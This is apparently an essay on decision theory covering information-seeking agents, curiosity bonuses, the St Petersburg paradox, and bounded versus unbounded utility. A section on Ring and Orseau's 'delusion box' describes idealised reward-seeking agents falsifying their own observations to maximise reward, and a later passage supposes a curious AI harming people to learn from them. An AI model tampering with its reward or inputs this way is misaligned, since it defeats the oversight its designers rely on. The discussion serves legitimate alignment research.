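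Not every learner reaches such a point. Depending on what she is learning and how, her total gain can behave like the utility of any of the four agents in the coin-flip example:

| What she learns | Expected gain from n observations | Limit | Which agent it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 hypotheses is true, from reliable even tests | n bits, up to 10 | 10 bits, reached | Capped |
| The same, from tests that are wrong one time in five | keeps rising towards 10 bits | 10 bits, never reached | Exponential |
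| A length, from measurements with random errors | ½ log₂(1 + n) bits | none | Logarithmic |
| The digits of an endless random binary number | n bits | none | Linear |

The formula for the length assumes that her initial uncertainty and the measurement errors both follow bell curves of the same width. She then gains 1 bit from 3 measurements, 2 bits from 15 and 3 bits from 63.

The last two learners have no limit on the total information they can expect to gain, because their starting entropy is infinite, but infinite entropy doesn't guarantee that learning will go on forever. Suppose a learner thinks that the truth lies in group k with probability 1/2ᵏ, and that group k contains 2 to the power 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses. Finding the right hypothesis within group k takes 2ᵏ bits. Multiplied by its probability, each group adds one bit to the expected total, which is infinite because there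 are infinitely many groups. Yet the truth lies in one particular group, so the actual total is always finite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. If it is group 3, the learner gains 3 bits by finding out the group and 8 more by finding the hypothesis, and then has nothing left to learn.

### Hypotheses nobody had thought of

These calculations assume that the learner has thought of every hypothesis in advance. If she hasn't, ordinary updating can't introduce the missing ones, because it never gives a positive probability to something that started with none. "Reverse Bayesianism" (Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for someone who becomes aware of new possibilities. She transfers some probability to them from the old ones, but keeps the relative odds among the old ones the same.

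Suppose that after her ten tests, the learner thinks of 1,023 rival explanations and considers each as likely as the one she had settled on. Her uncertainty is back at 10 bits, and she can begin again. If this kept happening, she would never run out, much as Rescher argued that answers keep raising new questions. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability to transfer to the new explanations, and nothing in it ensures that she will think of any. She might also lack a reason to keep looking. After the tenth test, every further observation had an expected gain of zero under the hypotheses she had then, so if she wanted only information gain, she might never have made the observation that suggested the rivals.

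### Agents that seek only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) presents an idealised agent whose only goal is to explore its world. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau) describes a version that begins with all the computer programs that might be generating its observations and gives each a weight. Every observation rules out the programs that would have produced something else. If ρ(h) is the total weight of the programs still consistent with the history h, the agent's utility is −ρ(h), and it acts to make this as high as possible a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, suppose four programs remain, each with a weight of ¼. If all four predict the same thing behind the left door but split two against two about the right door, the agent opens the right one, which raises its utility from −1 to −½.

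Orseau proved that a knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of rules about how far ahead it looks. This means that its choices eventually become as good, by its own standard, as those of an agent that knew the environment from the start. AIXI, the best-known idealised reward-seeker, has no such guarantee. A reward-seeker has to give up some reward to explore, and may stop exploring too soon. For a knowledge-seeker, Orseau said in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), "exploration is exploitation".

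The agent's utility can't rise above zero, and in any particular world the limit is lower because the total weight of the surviving programs can't fall below the weight of the true one. Under the usual weighting, a program of L bits has a weight of 2^(−L), so in a deterministic world generated by a 1,000-bit program, the agent can gain at most 1,000 bits of information, however long it explores.

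Orseau acknowledged that if the world contains randomness, this agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Each burst of static makes the agent's exact history less probable, which the agent treats as learning. If a screen shows one of 256 random symbols at every step, each symbol adds 8 bits of surprise but rules out no theory of how the world works, so the information gain is zero.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) therefore built a successor that maximises expected information gain. They show that it doesn't count noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps, whereas an agent whose only goal is to predict well might jump into one where every future observation would be the same.

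*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking surprise and seeking information coincide in a deterministic world. *AIXIjs* (2017) demonstrates how they can differ when the world is not deterministic, using a small simulated grid with a source of noise next to the agent's starting square. Two surprise-seeking agents stayed to watch the noise and stopped exploring, but the information-seeking agent ignored it.

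### A device that falsifies observations

Ring and Orseau also asked what different agents would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations with anything it likes. They compared four kinds:

- A reward-seeker programs the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.
- A goal-seeker, which wants to observe that it has reached some goal, programs the box to show this if doing so is quicker than achieving the goal.
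- A prediction-seeker programs the box to show a simple sequence that it can always predict.
- A knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows what it told the box to show.

The reward-seeker needs to be fairly sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from not using the box if it exists. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while not using it is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if rewards are perfect in a world without a box. The agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r), which is two-thirds if r is 0.5.

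Ring and Orseau call these arguments, not proofs. Their argument about the knowledge-seeker concerns an ideal agent that already knows how its environment works, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, objects that seeking knowledge is too specialised a goal to help with most of the agents people will want to build. He proposes defining an agent's utility by the state of the world as the agent models it, instead of by its observations, so that the agent gains nothing by falsifying those observations. Later research on reward tampering addresses the same problem.

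Orseau told MIRI that seeking knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal that an agent cannot fake. The claim depends on the agent's memory being secure. If a learner scored each gain in information as it occurred and could erase what it knew, it could keep raising its score by relearning the same ten bits.

### Curiosity as a bonus

A real system can't keep track of every possible program, so engineers who want a reinforcement learner to explore usually add a curiosity bonus to its reward. One kind of bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a place. If it is proportional to 1/√n on the nth visit, for example, the hundredth visit earns a tenth of what the first did. The bonus per visit approaches zero, but the total grows without limit, reaching about 19 times the first bonus after 100 visits and about 199 times after 10,000.

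Another kind rewards the agent for observations it failed to predict, so it keeps getting rewarded for watching static on a detuned television. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this problem in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). When they put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel at random, it explored the maze much more slowly. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a remedy in 1991: reward improvement in the agent's predictions instead of the errors. The agent then gets no reward for static, which never becomes more predictable, or for anything it has already learned to predict. But improvement is hard to measure in a large system.

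In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda and colleagues had the agent predict something different, the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network given the current screen. The same screen always produces the same output, so the agent's errors shrink as it sees more screens of a similar type. Their agent averaged 8,152 points at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, compared with 4,753 for an average human player.

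*CDE* (Dai and colleagues, 2025) applied similar bonuses to a language model learning mathematics. The model was rewarded for answers to which it had assigned low probability, and for problems on which several estimates of its likely success differed. Such bonuses are a means to better performance on the task, like the aspirations that Dubey and colleagues gave their simulated agents, so they don't make knowledge the system's final goal.

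### Would a maximally curious AI be safe?

Elon Musk has suggested making curiosity an AI's final goal. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said that a maximally curious AI that tried to understand the universe would be good for humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

The writer Scott Alexander replied in *Contra the xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that an AI could be interested in people without helping them flourish. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but once they had found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown. The same point follows more generally from the entropy limit. If an AI valued people only for what it could learn from them, their value to it would fall as it understood them better, and it might learn more by making them suffer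 than by leaving them alone.

Musk could reply that people keep doing new things, so an AI would never finish learning about them. This would give it a reason to keep some people alive, but not to keep everyone alive or to treat them well. Much of what people do is also unpredictable but uninformative, and better-designed curious agents ignore such behavior. Ring and Orseau's result doesn't help him either. It suggests that a knowledge-seeker would observe the world honestly, but such an agent could still take the world apart to see how it works.

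## Can a rational agent have unbounded utility?

A learner's expected information gain can be infinite even when the amount it actually gains is certain to be finite. The St. Petersburg game, devised three centuries ago, has the same property: every possible prize is finite, but the expected prize is infinite. This game and its later variants are the main reason for thinking that a rational agent's utility must be bounded.

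### The St Petersburg gamble

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of this kind in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, which has a probability of 1/2^n, the player wins 2^n dollars. The expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, so a person who cared only about expected winnings would pay any price for a ticket. Yet people rarely offer more than 10 dollars to play a version of the game with prizes half as large, according to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010).

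One early reply was that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the casino has only 2^30 dollars, a little over a billion, a ticket is worth only 31 dollars on average. But this reply changes the game and doesn't tell us how to value a ticket if the casino could pay every prize.

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli gave a better answer in 1738. He thought that a gain adds less to a person's utility the richer they are, in inverse proportion to their wealth w. This makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Someone who pays c dollars for a ticket then has an expected gain in utility of

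Σ (1/2^n) × [ln(w − c + 2^n) − ln w]

This sum is finite, and setting it to zero gives the highest price worth paying, about 11 dollars for someone with 1,000 dollars and about 21 dollars for a millionaire. Gabriel Cramer had already suggested using the square root of wealth, which also makes the sum finite.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes make the expected utility infinite again. If utility has no upper bound, for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2^n. Offering that prize with a probability of 1/2^n gives an expected utility of at least 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. For Cramer's player, prizes of 4^n dollars are enough. For Bernoulli's, they have to be e^(2^n) dollars, so the first four are about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million. The exponential agent from the coin-flip example avoids the problem because its utility never exceeds 1.

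Peters claims to resolve Menger's difficulty as well as Bernoulli's. He thinks a gambler should consider how fast her wealth would grow over time, instead of averaging over outcomes of which only one will happen. This leads him to Bernoulli's logarithmic formula without any assumption about utility. But with Menger's prizes, the formula still gives an infinite result at any ticket price below the player's entire wealth.

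### Why the classical theories exclude it

Menger's gamble conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition. Suppose B has utility 1 and C has utility 0. If the gamble is better than B, continuity requires some mixture of the gamble and C to be exactly as good as B. But any chance of the gamble, even one in a million, has infinite expected utility, so no such mixture exists. Goodsell (2023), in *Unbounded Utility*, counts von Neumann and Morgenstern among the theorists who set no limit on the utility of outcomes but exclude any gamble whose prizes have unlimited utility.

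In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage instead derived both an agent's probabilities and her utilities from seven postulates about how she ranks acts. An act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Peter Fishburn and Savage later discovered that the postulates also imply bounded utility, a result Fishburn reported in 1970. Savage had not foreseen this, according to Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (1993).

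The postulate that conflicts most directly with unbounded utility is the seventh, P7. Roughly, it states that if one act is at least as good as every outcome another act could have, then it is at least as good as the other act. We can see the conflict as follows:

1. Let M be an act whose outcomes have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.
2. M is better than any single outcome. If it paid nothing after the first n tosses, it would have an expected utility of n, and in fact it pays more than that.
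3. Let M+ be the same as M, except that its first prize has a utility of 3. M+ is better than M, because it is better half the time and otherwise the same.
4. By step 2, M is better than every outcome of M+. By P7, M is therefore at least as good as M+, which contradicts step 3.

The sixth postulate, P6, also contributes, because it ensures that the agent can divide the world into events as improbable as the argument needs.

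Wakker thinks that the real culprit is Savage's requirement that the agent rank every possible act. He proves that an agent can satisfy versions of all the other postulates and still have unbounded utility. She must rank all acts with finitely many outcomes, which I'll call finite acts here only for the length of the list below, and she may rank others if they meet two conditions:

- Each act is exactly as good as some finite act.
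- If an act is better than some finite act, it stays better when its best outcomes are capped at a high enough level. Likewise, if it is worse, it stays worse when its worst outcomes are raised to a low enough level.

Wakker calls the second condition truncation-continuity. An agent who meets all his conditions maximises expected utility, and every act she ranks has a finite expected utility.

For example, suppose a gamble gives a utility of 2^n with probability 1/3^n for each positive integer n, and otherwise 0. Its prizes have no upper limit, but its expected utility is ⅔ + 4/9 + 8/27 + … = 2. Capping the prizes at 1,024 lowers this only to about 1.97, and higher caps bring it as close to 2 as we like. By contrast, any cap on the prizes of M changes its expected utility from infinite to finite.

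Truncation-continuity also excludes a gamble that is equally likely to win or lose 2^n. An agent might value this gamble the same as getting nothing, since the wins and losses mirror each other, but capping the wins at any level makes the gamble's expected utility minus infinity.

So P7 rules out unbounded utility only for an agent who has to rank acts like M. An agent with unbounded utility can keep P7 and leave those acts unranked, as Wakker proposes, or rank them and give up P7.

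### A ticket with no fair price

Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, examine what goes wrong for an agent who does rank such gambles. Their example is Lin, who values every dollar equally, however many she has. A St Petersburg ticket is worth more to her than any finite number of dollars, because the first n tosses alone are worth n dollars.

The ticket can't be worth an infinite amount either. Suppose Lin has something she values more than any finite sum, such as true love. If she traded it for the ticket, she would be certain to end up with a finite sum, which she values less. Every possible price is therefore too low or too high.

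Other gambles can lack an exact price simply because no existing coin has the right value. A one-in-six chance of a dollar is worth a sixth of a dollar to Lin, and a mint could make a coin worth that much. But no new coin would exactly match the value of the St Petersburg ticket. Some philosophers have tried to measure infinite gambles with larger number systems, such as the surreal numbers, but a sure outcome with any such utility would still be either better or worse than the ticket.

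This is a problem for theories that give every gamble a utility, but not yet for Lin, who could compare the ticket with everything else without assigning it a number.

### Two tickets

Lin owns ticket A, and a stranger in Long Beach offers her ticket B plus 100 dollars for it. Ticket B is for a separate game with its own coin. The trip costs 50 dollars, and the trade looks like a good deal, so Lin goes. When she arrives, she learns that B pays 16 dollars. Since A is worth more to her than any finite sum, she won't trade it for a total of 116 dollars. She goes home with ticket A and 50 dollars less.

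Lin would have done the same whatever the outcome of B. One strategy dominates another if it is certain to turn out at least as well and might turn out better. Staying at home dominates going and keeping A, yet Lin followed the worse strategy by doing what she preferred at each step.

Lin could avoid the wasted trip by predicting her change of mind, but Russell and Isaacs describe another case in which foresight harms her. The stranger will come to her, tell her what A pays and offer to trade her B for A and 100 dollars. She can pay 50 dollars to keep him away. Lin knows that she will accept the trade whatever she hears about A. Because B minus 100 dollars looks worse to her now than A minus 50 dollars, she pays. But if she had met him and kept A, she would have lost nothing. Lin pays to avoid free information, which, by Good's theorem, agents with finite expected utilities have no reason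 to refuse.

The agent could also make a plan at the start and stick to it even when it looks bad. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one decision in her life.

They trace the problem to the Countable Sure Thing Principle, which Lin violates. Take a list of events, possibly infinite, each of which has a positive probability and exactly one of which will happen. The principle has two parts:

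- If A is at least as good as B given each event on the list, then A is at least as good as B.
- If A is also strictly better given at least one of the events, then A is strictly better than B.

Lin prefers A given any particular result for B, so by this principle she should prefer A overall. But she also prefers B given any particular result for A, so she should prefer B overall.

Savage's theory includes the same principle for finite lists. Philosophers often defend the finite version by showing that people who violate it choose dominated strategies or avoid free information. Russell and Isaacs argue that this defence supports the infinite version just as well. They point out that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary, since nobody has a finite list of everything they might see out of a window.

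### Is bounded utility the only way out?

The principle rules out any gamble that is better than all its possible outcomes. Any gamble is a mixture of its outcomes and also a mixture of copies of itself. If it were better than each outcome, by the principle the mixture of copies would be better than the mixture of outcomes, so the gamble would be better than itself.

An agent can satisfy the principle without having bounded utility in the ordinary sense. Russell and Isaacs imagine Maggie, who prefers any chance of going to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, and prefers the park to staying at home. She compares two gambles by their chances of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. For her the aquarium is infinitely better than the park, so no assignment of ordinary numbers to the three outcomes fits her preferences, but she never faces Lin's problems.

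What the principle rules out is an endless series of gambles, each at least twice as good as the one before. Here "twice as good" means that an even chance of the better gamble or some fixed baseline is at least as good as the other gamble for certain. Russell and Isaacs call the absence of any such series Limitedness. For agents with complete and transitive preferences, they prove that four conditions are equivalent:

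- The agent satisfies the infinite version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which is the Countable Sure Thing Principle restated for gambles with known probabilities.
- Every gamble has a value that some outcome, real or imaginary, could have.
- The agent satisfies Limitedness and the ordinary independence condition.
- Sequences of bounded numbers represent the agent's preferences, compared like words in a dictionary, with later numbers mattering only if the earlier ones tie.

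Under the last condition, an agent may care infinitely more about today's happiness than tomorrow's, infinitely more about tomorrow's than the next day's, and so on forever. Oddly, she can't care infinitely more about each day's happiness than about the previous day's.

Russell and Isaacs don't claim to have settled the matter, and they admit that they are not sure what to think about Methuselah, a character from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). Methuselah would give up a dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if the number of extra years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable to Russell and Isaacs, but someone could put him in Lin's position by offering him a St Petersburg gamble with years as prizes.

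### A contradiction without utilities

A similar contradiction arises even if the agent has no utility function and can't compare every pair of gambles. It needs only three assumptions:

- There is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on. An even chance of X₀ or X₁ is better than X₀, and an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome in the series is always better than the current outcome for certain.
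- Replacing every part of a gamble with something better improves the gamble, even if it has infinitely many parts.
- The agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.

Let G be a gamble with a ½ chance of X₀, a ¼ chance of X₁, a ⅛ chance of X₂ and so on. We can improve every part of G by replacing X₀ with an even chance of X₀ or X₁, X₁ with an even chance of X₀ or X₂, and so on. The new gamble has a ¼ chance of X₁, a ⅛ chance of X₂ and so on, with the remaining ½ going to X₀. This is G again, so G is better than itself.

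An agent whose utility is unbounded in both directions has to give up an even weaker principle, that a lottery over good gambles is always good and a lottery over bad gambles is always bad. Suppose a gamble's outcomes have utilities of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on. They contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on to its expected utility. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, every pair is worse than nothing, so the gamble is a lottery over bad gambles. If we leave the first outcome on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth and so on, the first outcome and every pair are better than nothing, so the same gamble is a lottery over good gambles. The principle therefore implies that the gamble is both bad and good, which is a contradiction.

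### Could anyone face such a gamble?

All these arguments depend on a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes of ever greater value. An agent could consistently have a utility function that is unbounded but finite for every outcome if none of her options were such a gamble. Among gambles with finite expected utilities, the Countable Sure Thing Principle holds, because a gamble's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities given each event.

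The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this position by arguing that anyone who offers a St Petersburg gamble is lying, since nobody has an unlimited bank. Goodsell replies that the offer doesn't have to be reliable, as long as the player thinks the chance of being paid falls slowly enough as the prizes grow. Suppose she thinks a bookmaker will pay a prize of 2^n with probability 1/n. Her expected utility is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is still infinite. If she thinks the probability is 1/n², her expected utility is only about 1.64.

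Martin Smith and Frank Hong offer another reason to exclude such gambles. They hold that whatever an agent knows has a probability of 1, and that she always knows some limit on how well or badly her choices could turn out. On this view, she might know before the game starts that the coin won't land tails a hundred times in a row. Goodsell objects that seeing an early head would surely make her more certain of this, which couldn't happen if its probability were already 1.

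Whether an agent's options all have finite expected utilities depends on what she believes. Her beliefs could be reasonable and still make very good outcomes too probable for her expected utilities to be finite. Learners that give some probability to every computable hypothesis are especially likely to have this problem. She also has to limit how she combines gambles. She can rank each prize in Menger's gamble, but not the gamble itself, which offers the nth prize with probability 1/2^n.

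### Does infinity excuse a certain loss?

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne deny that rational people must avoid dominated options in infinite cases. One of their arguments is that sometimes every option is dominated. If someone offers you as many dollars as you name, a larger number would always have been better, but you have to name some number.

Russell and Isaacs answer that this doesn't describe Lin, because she could have stayed at home, and no other strategy dominates that one. Another argument from Arntzenius and his co-authors does apply to her. They say that a person may choose rationally at every step and still lose, because she can't control what her future self will do. Lin's decision to travel and her refusal to trade would then both be rational, like the choices of two people whose interests conflict. But Russell and Isaacs point out that this excuse doesn't depend on infinity,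 and would equally excuse someone who loses money by violating Savage's finite principle.

This reply shows only that one popular defence of the finite principle extends to infinite cases. Russell and Isaacs themselves say that arguments about long-run results and about bets made at a single time don't extend so easily.

### Comparing gambles by their differences

Other philosophers keep unbounded utility and try to extend expected utility theory to infinite gambles. Adding 1 unit of utility to every prize in the St Petersburg gamble plainly improves it, but both versions have infinite expected utility, so comparing expected utilities doesn't rank the improved version higher. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory (2008) instead averages the difference in utility between two options across states of the world. The difference here is always 1, so the improved version is better by 1 on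 Colyvan's theory.

The method is less useful for Lin's two tickets. If we average the differences for each result of A and then combine the averages, B comes out infinitely better, but A comes out infinitely better if we start with each result of B. Order also matters for Harris Nover and Alan Hájek's Pasadena gamble, whose prizes alternate between gains and losses. Its expected utility is 1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …, which is about 0.69 if we add the terms in that order, but other orders can give any total.

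Comparing differences can also conflict with the idea that only the probabilities of outcomes matter. Suppose one ticket pays 2^n if the first head comes on the nth toss, and another ignores the first toss and starts counting from the second. Both tickets give each prize with the same probability, so they seem equally good. But whenever the second ticket pays 2^n, the first is equally likely to pay 2 or 2^(n+1), for an average of 2^n + 1, so the first is better by 1 on average whatever the second pays.

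Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane respond by denying that gambles with the same probabilities for the same outcomes must be equally good. Goodsell thinks this gives up too much, and he shows that it still doesn't save the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle implies that the first ticket is better than the second, but also that both are exactly as good as a third ticket based on another coin. His argument uses the assumption about equal probabilities only for gambles with finitely many outcomes.

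### A consistent theory of unbounded utility

Goodsell therefore gives up the Countable Sure Thing Principle and asks how much of ordinary decision theory remains. In his theory, every real number is the utility of some outcome, and the agent has complete and transitive preferences over all gambles on an endless series of coin tosses. These preferences also satisfy Savage's finite sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance. Under stochastic dominance, gamble A is at least as good as gamble B if, for every outcome, A is at least as likely as B to produce something better than that outcome. A is strictly better if it is also strictly more likely than B to do so for some outcome.

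He proves that these conditions are consistent. The main idea is to cap each gamble's gains and losses at some level t and compare expected utilities as t rises. One gamble counts as at least as good as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every t above some level. With a cap of 2^N, the St Petersburg gamble has an expected utility of N + 1, which exceeds any fixed amount once N is large enough.

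This rule doesn't decide every case. If a gamble's prizes are −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on, with the usual probabilities, its capped expected utility keeps swinging between −⅔ and −⅓ as the cap rises, so the rule doesn't determine whether the gamble is better than a certain loss of ½. Goodsell uses a mathematical device called an ultrafilter to prove that some complete ranking fills all such gaps without violating his conditions, although the proof doesn't give an agent a practical way to use it. Wakker had written in 1993 that he knew of no sensible complete ranking of these gambles.

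The theory must give up P7 as well as the Countable Sure Thing Principle, by the argument about M and M+. Goodsell's conditions imply that the agent maximises expected utility when gambles have finitely many outcomes, but not always when they have infinitely many. For example, a gamble that pays n with probability 1/2^n has an expected utility of 2, but any cap on its prizes brings this below 2, so some rankings that satisfy his conditions place the uncapped gamble below a guaranteed 2. He could add a condition to rule out these rankings, but he thinks we shouldn't, because the most natural argument for it depends on the Countable Sure Thing Principle.

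### What the contradictions prove

Goodsell's proof means that unbounded utility is consistent with the standard conditions for gambles with finitely many outcomes, even if the agent also ranks every infinite gamble. Deriving a contradiction requires a further principle about infinite gambles, such as P7 or the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Anyone who thinks unbounded utility is irrational has to argue that rationality requires one of these principles.

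The best argument for the infinite version of this principle is Russell and Isaacs's comparison with the finite case. It challenges people whose reason for accepting the finite principle is that violating it leads to dominated strategies. But we can also defend the finite principle by saying that what happens in one event shouldn't affect how much we value what would happen in another. This lets us improve a gamble by replacing what would happen in one event at a time with something better, but after any finite number of replacements, infinitely many events remain. Concluding that replacing them all would improve the gamble requires a further assumption, which a defender of unbounded utility denies.

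Lin's losses result from denying it. She can avoid them by having no preferences about gambles with infinite expected utilities, but only if she never believes she faces one. Even then, she will give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one, which many people find harder to accept than any of the problems with infinite gambles.

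## What is the price of putting a ceiling on utility?

An agent whose utility has a ceiling will not always give up a certain good for a tiny chance of a greater one. Once its utility is near the ceiling, no prize can make up for even a small extra risk. But it will also refuse some trades that look excellent.

### Trading with the devil

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, so its owner almost certainly dies that night.

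Suppose the dying person's utility from x more years of life is 1 − e^(−x/100), which is the exponential agent's function on a longer scale.

| Trades made | Years | Chance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.99696 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.99601 |

She refuses the fourth trade however large the prize, because no ticket with that chance of working can have an expected utility above 0.99601. When her ticket offers 1,000 years, she won't give up more than about 1/22,000 of her chance for any number of extra years. She would stop at some point with any bounded utility function, but the function affects when. With 1 − e^(−x/1,000,000), she would stop after seven trades instead of three.

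The logarithmic agent also stops, after about 1,000 trades, but only because the prizes grow too slowly for it. It would make the next trade if the devil multiplied the years by 100 instead of 10.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any ranking of such prospects must have at least one of three properties:

- Recklessness: for any finite prize, however good, and any positive probability, however small, some larger finite prize with that probability is better than the original prize for certain.
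- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" decrease in probability, there is some prize and some slight decrease in its probability for which no larger finite prize would compensate.
- Intransitivity: some A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A isn't better than C.

Recklessness is essentially what other philosophers call fanaticism. To see why there is no fourth possibility, suppose a ranking isn't timid. Then for some small fraction, say a thousandth, a large enough prize always makes up for losing that fraction of the chance of winning. Starting from a guaranteed prize, 13,809 such steps bring the chance below one in a million, and each step is an improvement. If the ranking is transitive, the final gamble is therefore better than the guaranteed prize. The same argument works for any starting prize and any final chance, so the ranking is reckless.

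An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't. Risk aversion alone doesn't prevent recklessness. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, for example, an agent may treat a probability p as p², so that one chance in a million counts as one in a trillion. But if its utility has no upper limit, some prize is worth more than a trillion times what it has now, and the agent will give up what it has for a one-in-a-million chance at that prize.

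An agent with intransitive preferences could make every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. The devil could then charge it for the first ticket and start again. Beckstead and Thomas leave the option of intransitive preferences to others, though they think their paradox gives it some support.

Many people find fanaticism the least acceptable of the three, since no prize seems worth giving up a long and happy life for a one in 10^21 chance of winning it. This intuition is some evidence that a person's own extra years have bounded value. It is weaker evidence about other people's lives, because saving someone seems no less important when a billion others have already been saved. A floor on utility is even harder to defend because, as Beckstead and Thomas observe, additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

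Fanaticism has further drawbacks if infinite prizes are possible. If a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of a huge finite prize to a guaranteed good, she should also prefer the same chance of an infinite prize to that good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a future civilisation that could build a utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to produce infinite value. Fanatics would probably keep looking however unlikely success became, unless they were certain it was impossible.

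### What timid agents must refuse

A timid theory might imply that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. Beckstead and Thomas test this with an imaginary machine that saves 1,000 people if a raffle ticket wins. The ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning. An improved machine saves 10,000, but in one per cent of winning cases it malfunctions and saves only 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. After 1,000 such changes, the machine has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody.

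Each change looks like a clear improvement. But if a timid theory is transitive and ranks the first machine at least as high as the last, it must reject at least one of the changes. Rejecting a change means treating the loss of one life in a malfunction as at least as important as a tenfold gain that is 99 times as likely.

A ceiling on utility can give strange results even at fifty-fifty odds. Suppose an agent must choose between two coin flips. The first gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years brings the agent's utility close enough to its ceiling, it will choose the first flip to avoid risking the extra second of misery.

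A ceiling also doesn't rule out all long shots. In another of Beckstead and Thomas's cases, the citizens of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but can't exclude the possibility that the records were forged. They can either bet on a modest benefit for everyone alive if the records are genuine, or bet on one for a few people if the records are forged. If the records are genuine, the world is already near the ceiling, so benefiting everyone adds almost nothing. A timid theory may therefore recommend betting on forgery.

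### Lives that the choice cannot affect

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes someone with $2,000 to donate. One charity would use it to prevent a death from malaria for certain. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Donating to it has a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value theory favours the research even if that chance is one in 10^100, and would still favour it if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

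Wilkinson agrees that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust our intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict on a fingerprint match when the chance of a false positive is one in 100 as when it is one in a million. He argues that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences, such as making what we should choose depend on what happened in ancient Egypt.

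Philosophers had already used Egypt against the view that a world is better the higher its average welfare. On that view, whether adding happy people improves the world depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A ceiling can have a similar effect. Suppose a world with x million happy lives has utility x/(x + 1), which never reaches 1. An agent can add a million happy lives for certain or take an even chance of adding 3 million:

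- If nobody else ever lives, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, so the agent should play safe.
- If 9 million happy people lived in ancient Egypt, the figures are about 0.909 and 0.912, so it should gamble.

An archaeologist's discovery could therefore change what the agent ought to do, even though nothing it does will affect the Egyptians.

This doesn't happen with every bounded function. If utility is 1 − e^(−x), adding the same past lives to every outcome shrinks all differences in utility by the same proportion, so the choice stays the same. But Beckstead and Thomas have an argument that also applies to an agent with this function. Suppose one project would create a trillion happy lives with a probability of one half, and another would create 30 million with a probability of one in two trillion. The first is plainly better. Now suppose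 that a distant galaxy contains 30 million happy people exactly when the first project would succeed, and is otherwise empty. The first project would then succeed only in a world where utility was already within 10^(−13) of the ceiling, so it would add less than 5 × 10^(−14) to expected utility. The second would succeed only when the galaxy was empty, and would add about ten times as much. The agent would therefore choose the second project, although neither project affects the galaxy.

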